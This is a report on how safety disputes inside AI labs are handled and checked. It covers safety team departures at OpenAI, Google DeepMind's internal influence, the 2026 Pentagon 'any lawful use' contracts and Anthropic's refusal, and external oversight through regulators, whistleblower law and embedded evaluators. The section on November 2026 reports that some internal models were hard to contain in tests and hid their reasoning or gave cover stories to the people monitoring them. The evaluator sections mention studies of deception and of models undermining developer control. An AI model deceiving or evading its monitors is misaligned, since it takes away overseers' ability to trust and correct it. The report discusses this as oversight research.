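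Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial." But Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other research groups.

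Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly that they were grateful to Leike and needed to "keep elevating our safety work." They wanted more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about future ones. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought critics had good reason to be skeptical but saw possible benefits in moving the safety researchers into the wider research organization. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model can influence it before it is finished. But they also lose their own budget and boss, so they have less protection when safety and development goals conflict.

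Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Their departures were a serious loss of expertise but put little pressure on the company, because the researchers did not leave together or make a joint demand. OpenAI could replace them or do without them one at a time. Staff had more leverage in November 2023, when they made a joint demand with a single deadline and had jobs waiting at Microsoft.

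Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month he resigned from OpenAI. A company should fear that kind of exit most, yet OpenAI did not change course to keep him. As far as is known, he had no sympathetic board majority to appeal to, because the new directors had expressed full confidence in Altman. Once OpenAI's safety leaders had lost the boardroom fight, the company's independence was of little use to them, and they depended on the chief executive's goodwill much as a team at Google would.

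### Hassabis and the seat at the table

Demis Hassabis spent years trying to get DeepMind a board that Google did not control, and came to believe that being trusted and included in decisions achieves more than a formal structure. His view is easier to understand given that OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The safety board that DeepMind's founders tried in 2015 also failed.

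A trusted insider can also act on problems nobody foresaw when drafting a contract. Insiders hear about plans early and can change them before executives commit to them publicly. Hassabis had this kind of influence for a long time. He gave away AlphaFold, and people familiar with his decisions have said that he declined a joint venture with OpenAI around 2019 and gave low priority to a financial trading project. These decisions show that he could put other aims ahead of revenue. But none involved holding back a dangerous model, so they are only indirect evidence that he could have done so.

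One objection is that this influence ends with the job. Since Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind in August 2026, he has had no vote or veto to use if Pichai stops listening to him. He also can't pass on the trust he has earned to his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu may be just as careful, but Google's leaders promoted him to get models into products faster, and an arrangement based on trust doesn't oblige him to share Hassabis's priorities.

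Leaders can lose formal powers as well as informal influence, but outsiders can usually see the loss of formal powers. When OpenAI's former directors lost theirs, OpenAI had to announce its new board, whereas Pichai could give Hassabis's opinions less weight without anyone outside the company noticing.

Hirschman saw a further danger in relying on insiders. Writing about officials who doubted the Vietnam War, he described how an administration can get used to its resident dissenter. Everyone expects the objection, listens politely and carries on, while the dissenter stays to keep what influence remains. It is unclear whether this ever happened to Hassabis, but it is a risk for anyone whose leverage consists of being present when decisions are made.

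Hassabis has described the limits of his position. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026) that April, he said that getting artificial general intelligence "safely over the line" mattered more than the commercial race, but that "we’re only one actor in this now." He counted five or six other leaders, as well as the Chinese labs, and called for more international cooperation. Neither a trusted position at Google nor the board DeepMind's founders wanted would give a leader any say over what those other labs do.

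### Doubts about the strongest models in November 2026

The same question has now come up at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading independent labs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates told Mills that the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

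Some employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and those who knew most about the possible consequences feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn’t make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us." Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. A delay is better evidence than a promise because it costs money, but the company gave too little detail for outsiders to judge how much it gave up. Anthropic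 is right that a model can do damage inside the company, so withholding it from customers would address only part of what the employees fear.

The leaders of both companies have said similar things in public. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe," and Altman has promoted his chief scientist's proposal for limits across the industry. Employees who want to slow down are therefore arguing with people who already acknowledge the danger. This may frustrate them, because an executive can agree with every warning and still say that the company can't stop unless its competitors do.

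In theory, these employees have more leverage than Gebru or Leike had, because both labs depend on them and rivals would readily hire most of them. Anthropic's share sale may also make it easier for its employees to leave once they can sell their shares. But moving to a rival lab makes little sense for someone who thinks nobody should be training these models. Employees would also find it hard to organize a joint threat to resign while some want better safeguards and others want training to stop.

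If the chief executive refuses them, safety-minded leaders at Anthropic could go to the directors or to the trust that can elect most of the board, and those at OpenAI could go to the safety committee or the foundation's board. Google employees with the same fears could write to Alphabet's directors, but those directors answer to shareholders. Mills did not report that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI had asked a board to stop a model.

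## What happened when the Pentagon put the same demand to both kinds of company?

In early 2026 the US Defense Department began pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Corporate parents and independent labs faced much the same demand within a few months of one another, so their responses are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all agreed and signed contracts. No lab head appears to have lost their job over these contracts, so this was not a leadership conflict in the sense used so far, but it does show how much people who object to a decision can achieve with and without the chief executive's support.

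### What the Pentagon asked for

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to The Jerusalem Post. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. A January 9 memo gave contractors 180 days to accept, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by Alex Turner, a research scientist who campaigned inside Google against the terms.

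The word "lawful" rules out less than it seems to. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say that US agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system, which amounts to mass surveillance. A company that accepts this wording gives up its right to object to any use Congress has not banned.

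### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but its contract still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to drop those limits, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26.

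The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds. He also ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). That order threatened Anthropic's sales to ordinary businesses, but Turner says Hegseth later backed down. Specialists told Bloomberg that the government had never imposed such a penalty on an American company (*Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment*, 2026).

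The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in March. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August she found one designation was "unlawful retaliation." *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) said the government would probably appeal.

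The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work.

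On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

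### OpenAI's deal and Altman's apology

OpenAI announced its own agreement on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and it said its contract protected them too, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

In response, customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees protested, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologized for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it, Nolan reported. After the backlash, OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical measures that restrict what its models will do, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s AI defense deal opens federal dollars, ignites ethical debate*.

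Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. But he cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. We also don't know which protections were in the first version, so we can't tell how much the protesters won. They did get an apology and a promise of new terms, which is more than Google's staff got.

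### Google, before and after Project Maven

Google's employees had won a similar argument in 2018 over Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project, according to NeuronFeed's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon amid employee opposition*, and several resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract. It also published AI Principles promising not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. The same year, it dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion contract.

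In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, whose lab had joined Google on the understanding that the military would not use its technology, co-wrote the announcement. He later told staff that the principles had not changed, because Google still weighed whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner replied that companies set principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later. Turner was right that something had changed, because the old pledge prohibited certain projects whatever their benefits.

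On April 27, 2026, more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging Sundar Pichai to turn down classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google signed the Pentagon deal at 4 p.m. that day, a source told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The letter later had about 1,000 signatures, by one DeepMind researcher's count.

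Google's contract says its AI "is not intended" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also denies Google any right to veto lawful government decisions, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock found no equivalent of OpenAI's apparent guarantee on surveillance. A Google spokesperson told Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses, but the contract gives Google no way to enforce that commitment.

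The 2026 protest was much smaller than the one over Maven. A former employee who resigned in 2018 told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. Layoffs had also made people more cautious. The DeepMind researcher said many employees did not know about the deal because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

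Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 Google only had to let a contract lapse. By 2026 it had seen the government blacklist Anthropic, and it could point out that its competitors had accepted the same phrase.

The 2018 employee protest over Maven still had some effect in 2026. The New York Times reported in March, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out once before. The Pentagon later decided to take that risk.

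### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner did not think Google would care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but he thought it might care about losing one or two people it could not replace. He settled on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg.

About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, although his own company had stayed silent. Turner then brought him a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a seven-seat review body. The chief scientist would appoint the body, and the cloud division would have two of the seats. Executives could overrule it, but any overruling would have to be disclosed in a yearly report to Google's AI employees.

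Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead it. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Senior managers had assured Turner throughout March that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. Google signed one before anyone gave him an answer on the proposal, and he resigned.

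Turner concluded that Dean never threatened to quit, because such a threat would have produced at least one binding limit. This is a guess, since Dean may have made the threat and lost, or he may have thought it would fail. He left Google in August, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon deal. Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person could have stopped the contract therefore remains untested.

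Turner also used the episode to attack Hassabis's belief that a trusted insider achieves more than a formal structure. He argued that Hassabis was in a position to influence the decision, yet the contract contained no binding restrictions. This criticism only holds if Hassabis wanted such restrictions. He may have supported the deal, since he had helped remove the weapons pledge and had argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. If so, the contract is better evidence of his opinions than of his influence.

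Turner acknowledged that Google had stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so its reviewers can block some weapons work when they know what a project is for. But Google may never learn this under a contract that allows any lawful purpose on classified networks.

### The London union drive

Axios reported that several other employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) quotes one of them, René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security, as saying that "none of this" was being debated within the company.

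Some of those who stayed at DeepMind's London office tried to form a union. In May, existing members of the Communication Workers Union at the lab, not the whole staff, voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The first two demands resemble what DeepMind's founders had sought years earlier, though the founders were bargaining for themselves.

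On May 20, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A union official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." On November 12, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

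On December 1, before the ballot, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 staff. Her article is sympathetic to the organizers but describes their biggest obstacle. Google's position is that a recognized union could bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Those are the standard subjects of compulsory recognition in Britain, so the staff could win the vote and still have no say over military contracts unless Google agreed to discuss them. The organizers' other hope is a strike, because models like Gemini need constant maintenance.

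The first thing staff win may be more freedom to speak. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over its military work, published her employment contract, which contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses, including for people who have already signed them.

### Did ownership make the difference?

OpenAI signed, so being independent was not enough to make a lab refuse. But every company with a corporate parent also signed, so ownership may still have mattered. Only two of the six companies were independent labs, because SpaceX had bought xAI by then. If one of the six had refused at random, the chance of it being an independent lab would have been one in three, so the pattern could easily be luck.

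A better explanation may be whether the people who objected had the power to decide. At Anthropic the chief executive objected. He had no parent company to overrule him, and his board does not appear to have tried. At Google the known objectors were researchers, a security director and perhaps the chief scientist, and Pichai could sign without persuading any of them.

OpenAI fits this explanation less well. The company said it shared Anthropic's limits, and Altman was free to insist on them, yet he signed. He may have believed that his contract protected them, or he may have cared about them less than Amodei did. The second possibility makes the explanation hard to disprove, because anyone who signs can be said never to have really objected. It is fairer to judge whether a company objected by what it did before the dispute. Anthropic had already put its limits into a contract, and Google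 had deleted its pledge a year earlier, so both then acted as the explanation would predict.

Project Maven counts against the idea that employees need control of a company to win, because the protesters of 2018 did not control Google and still won. Perhaps employees can win without control when giving in means losing one contract, but not when the government may punish the company for refusing. That would explain both of Google's decisions, but two episodes at one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

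The companies also had different things to lose. Google sells cloud services to many government agencies and faces antitrust cases, which Turner expected to make it more compliant. Anthropic had a reputation for caution to protect. It was also defending existing limits, while Google was negotiating two months after seeing what happened to a company that refused. A company could fear that treatment without agreeing with the Pentagon. Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic and still signed a deal similar to Google's.

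Anthropic has so far survived its refusal. It sold shares to the public in November with one of the two designations still in force, but the companies that signed in the spring could not have known this would happen.

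## Who outside the company can check the outcome?

Google's staff could not reopen the Pentagon deal once the company had signed it, and outsiders usually have even less power over a company's internal decisions. Some outsiders have a right to ask questions, including state attorneys general, shareholders, officials who receive whistleblowers' reports, and evaluators to whom two labs have recently given access. None of them is responsible for finding out why a company moved a particular executive. They can look into a leadership conflict only when it involves another of their responsibilities, such as protecting a charity's mission or the public's safety.

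### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

Two state attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because a nonprofit controlled the company. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even those incorporated elsewhere.

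OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed the company to keep the nonprofit in charge. Jennings spent about a year on her review and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser.

Several of the conditions they obtained strengthen OpenAI's safety committee. It can halt a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives all the information the directors regularly get. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, so the company's directors can't abolish it on their own.

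Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, the nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can then demand the relevant facts and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

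Dismissing a chief executive or moving a head of safety is not on that list. Delaware gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance," which might cover a reorganization of the boards but probably not a manager's transfer. California's office could ask about a departure, because senior people from the company must be available to meet with it every quarter, and members of a foundation board committee twice a year. But the agreement entitles the office only to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations and progress, not to any particular documents. Nobody has to publish what was discussed.

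Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign against the original plan, counted 20 concessions and called the deal "a substantial improvement," though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Experts and advocates quoted by LAist thought the for-profit company could still end up in charge. Both views may be right, since the attorneys general won real powers but have to notice a problem before they can use them.

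Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple face no such conditions, because no charity controls them. Neither does Anthropic, which has never been a nonprofit. OpenAI is subject to this check because it began as a nonprofit, and an independent lab without that history would not be.

### Shareholders

Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Most are requests for the company to publish a report or adopt a policy, and the board may legally ignore the result even if a majority votes in favor. US securities rules have also long let companies leave out proposals about ordinary business. The standard example is hiring and dismissing staff, so a proposal to reinstate a safety chief would probably not reach the ballot.

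At their 2024 annual meetings, Alphabet and Meta faced shareholder proposals asking for reports on the misinformation that their generative AI could create or spread. Roughly one vote in six was in favor at each company. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, so the proposal there could not have passed without his support. If he voted against it, more than 40% of the other votes were in favor. At Apple, which has no controlling shareholder, a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI won more than a third of the votes that year. It still failed, but a board that needs those shareholders' support in the next election of directors has some reason to respond.

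Shareholders of a Delaware company can also ask to inspect board minutes and other records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. These records are more useful for checking a dispute that reached the board, because the minutes may contain nothing about a chief executive's decision to move a division head.

Shareholders don't have much more power at an independent lab. OpenAI's investors don't choose its directors, and at Anthropic the trust and the founders outvote public shareholders.

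### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models, whether or not they have a corporate parent. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes a head of safety and probably includes the head of a whole AI division, although a company could argue that the division head wasn't responsible for managing such risks.

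The law protects these employees when they disclose information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own boss or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

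A leader who says a model needs another month of testing has expressed an opinion, which the company may overrule. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the same leader tells the chief executive that the release would break the published framework, and has good reason to think so, she has reported a violation of the law.

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly inform their officers and directors of the reports. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists, so someone in Yann LeCun's position could not rely on it when criticizing a former employer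 in a newspaper.

In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the act. The directive's list of forbidden retaliation includes demotion and "transfer of duties," which fits these conflicts well. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. The rules protect disclosures to the press only in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. They also may do little for someone employed in California or London, where most of the leaders in these disputes work.

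British law covers DeepMind's London staff, and in one respect it is broader than California's. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, with no minimum number of deaths. The worker still has to disclose information, and a tribunal might not count a general objection to the company's priorities as information.

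The United States has no comparable federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security weaknesses or serious dangers in AI systems. Existing federal law protects employees of listed companies, including Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic, but only if they report that the company is misleading its investors. A safety chief might qualify if the company's filings described safeguards that she knew it had abandoned.

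### Evaluators with access to the labs

Outside experts have tested AI models for years. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators often got limited access to the models, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

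Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting evaluators work inside their companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

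Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the review altogether. Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted it, but readers had to take the evaluators' word that they hadn't softened their conclusions to avoid having the review blocked.

OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, and METR will look for misbehavior in a large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

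Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out different terms, and the differences matter to anyone hoping to learn about an internal dispute.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluators may reveal about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to an employee's | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
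| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and staff conversations that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't verify independently | How the redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

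Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's program but argued that it broke Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be the people whose models it examines.

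Transluce is banned from publishing results about internal models. This is a serious limit, because in November employees at both companies were most worried about models that had not been released. Transluce will give its full findings to OpenAI's safety committee, which can stop a release, but the public won't see them.

An evaluator inside a lab can disagree with the lab in public, as METR has done. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

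A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can still withhold. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose the removals and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

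A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not share the missing information even with the committee. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work." Outsiders now have a better-informed account than before, but they still can't check the evidence behind it.

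It is also unclear what evaluators can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that AI companies don't usually make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has less reason than a nonprofit to publish alarming results.

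Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have announced anything comparable. Google DeepMind and Meta took part in an earlier METR study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Four companies shared models and information so that METR could judge whether AI agents inside the companies might start running without human permission. This let METR see unreleased systems at two AI divisions, but it did not have a team at either one.

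The gap between the two kinds of company may not last. Having a corporate parent doesn't prevent Google from inviting evaluators in, and both programs are only a few months old. They are also voluntary, so a chief executive can decline to renew them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

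### Scorecards

The best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the AI Safety Index, from a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A panel of outside experts grades each company in several areas, including governance, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI each got a D. On governance and accountability, Anthropic and OpenAI scored above Google DeepMind and Meta. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

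This is weak evidence that independent labs are easier to hold to account. The experts mostly graded written policies, and a company with an excellent policy can still push out an employee who uses it. Some of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies in a questionnaire whether they kept records of outside evaluators' tests, and one replied that it could avoid doing so on request, "if technically feasible." That answer doesn't show how often the company agreed to such requests. The July 2025 grades also predate the embedded evaluators, Anthropic's share sale and Google's change of AI chief.

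### One transfer at two kinds of company

Suppose a head of safety in California tells her chief executive that a new model is too dangerous to release. The company releases it anyway and, a week later, makes her a senior adviser with no staff. It thanks her and says she will focus on long-term research.

Suppose the head of a safety team in Google's AI division objects to a model and is then moved out of that role. Securities rules almost certainly don't require Alphabet to report the move, and no attorney general has a special agreement with the company. Shareholders have little to ask about, because the announcement doesn't mention a dispute and the board may never have discussed her. No evaluators are known to have the inside access they would need to notice that the person who objected to the model no longer runs the safety team.

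The remaining outside check is whistleblower law. If she warned her boss in writing that the release would break Google's published safety framework, or described a specific catastrophic danger, she has a reasonable case under SB 53. Google would have to show that it would have moved her anyway. A court could order the company to undo the transfer, and the lawsuit might make internal documents public. But the lawsuit would come too late to stop the release, and she would have to sue her own employer. Google could also settle with her before outsiders learned anything.

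At OpenAI she would have the same rights under SB 53. She could also take her objection to the safety committee before the release, and the committee could stop the release. Kolter could ask the company's directors about her transfer. If she told Apollo's evaluators what had happened, they could publish her account only if OpenAI confirmed it or they established the facts independently, but they could reveal that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. California's attorney general could raise the matter at the next quarterly meeting if anybody had told his office about it.

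No outside body has a comparable legal right to halt a release at Anthropic. METR's team might hear about the dispute sooner there, because its members have access much like an employee's and can talk to staff. They could not restore her to her post, and Anthropic could require them to leave out confidential details. She could also approach the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

At the independent labs, she therefore has more people to tell, including one group at OpenAI that could block the model's release. Getting her job back would depend on the same California law at all three companies. That law probably wouldn't help her if she had argued only that the model needed more testing, without pointing to a broken rule or a specific catastrophe.
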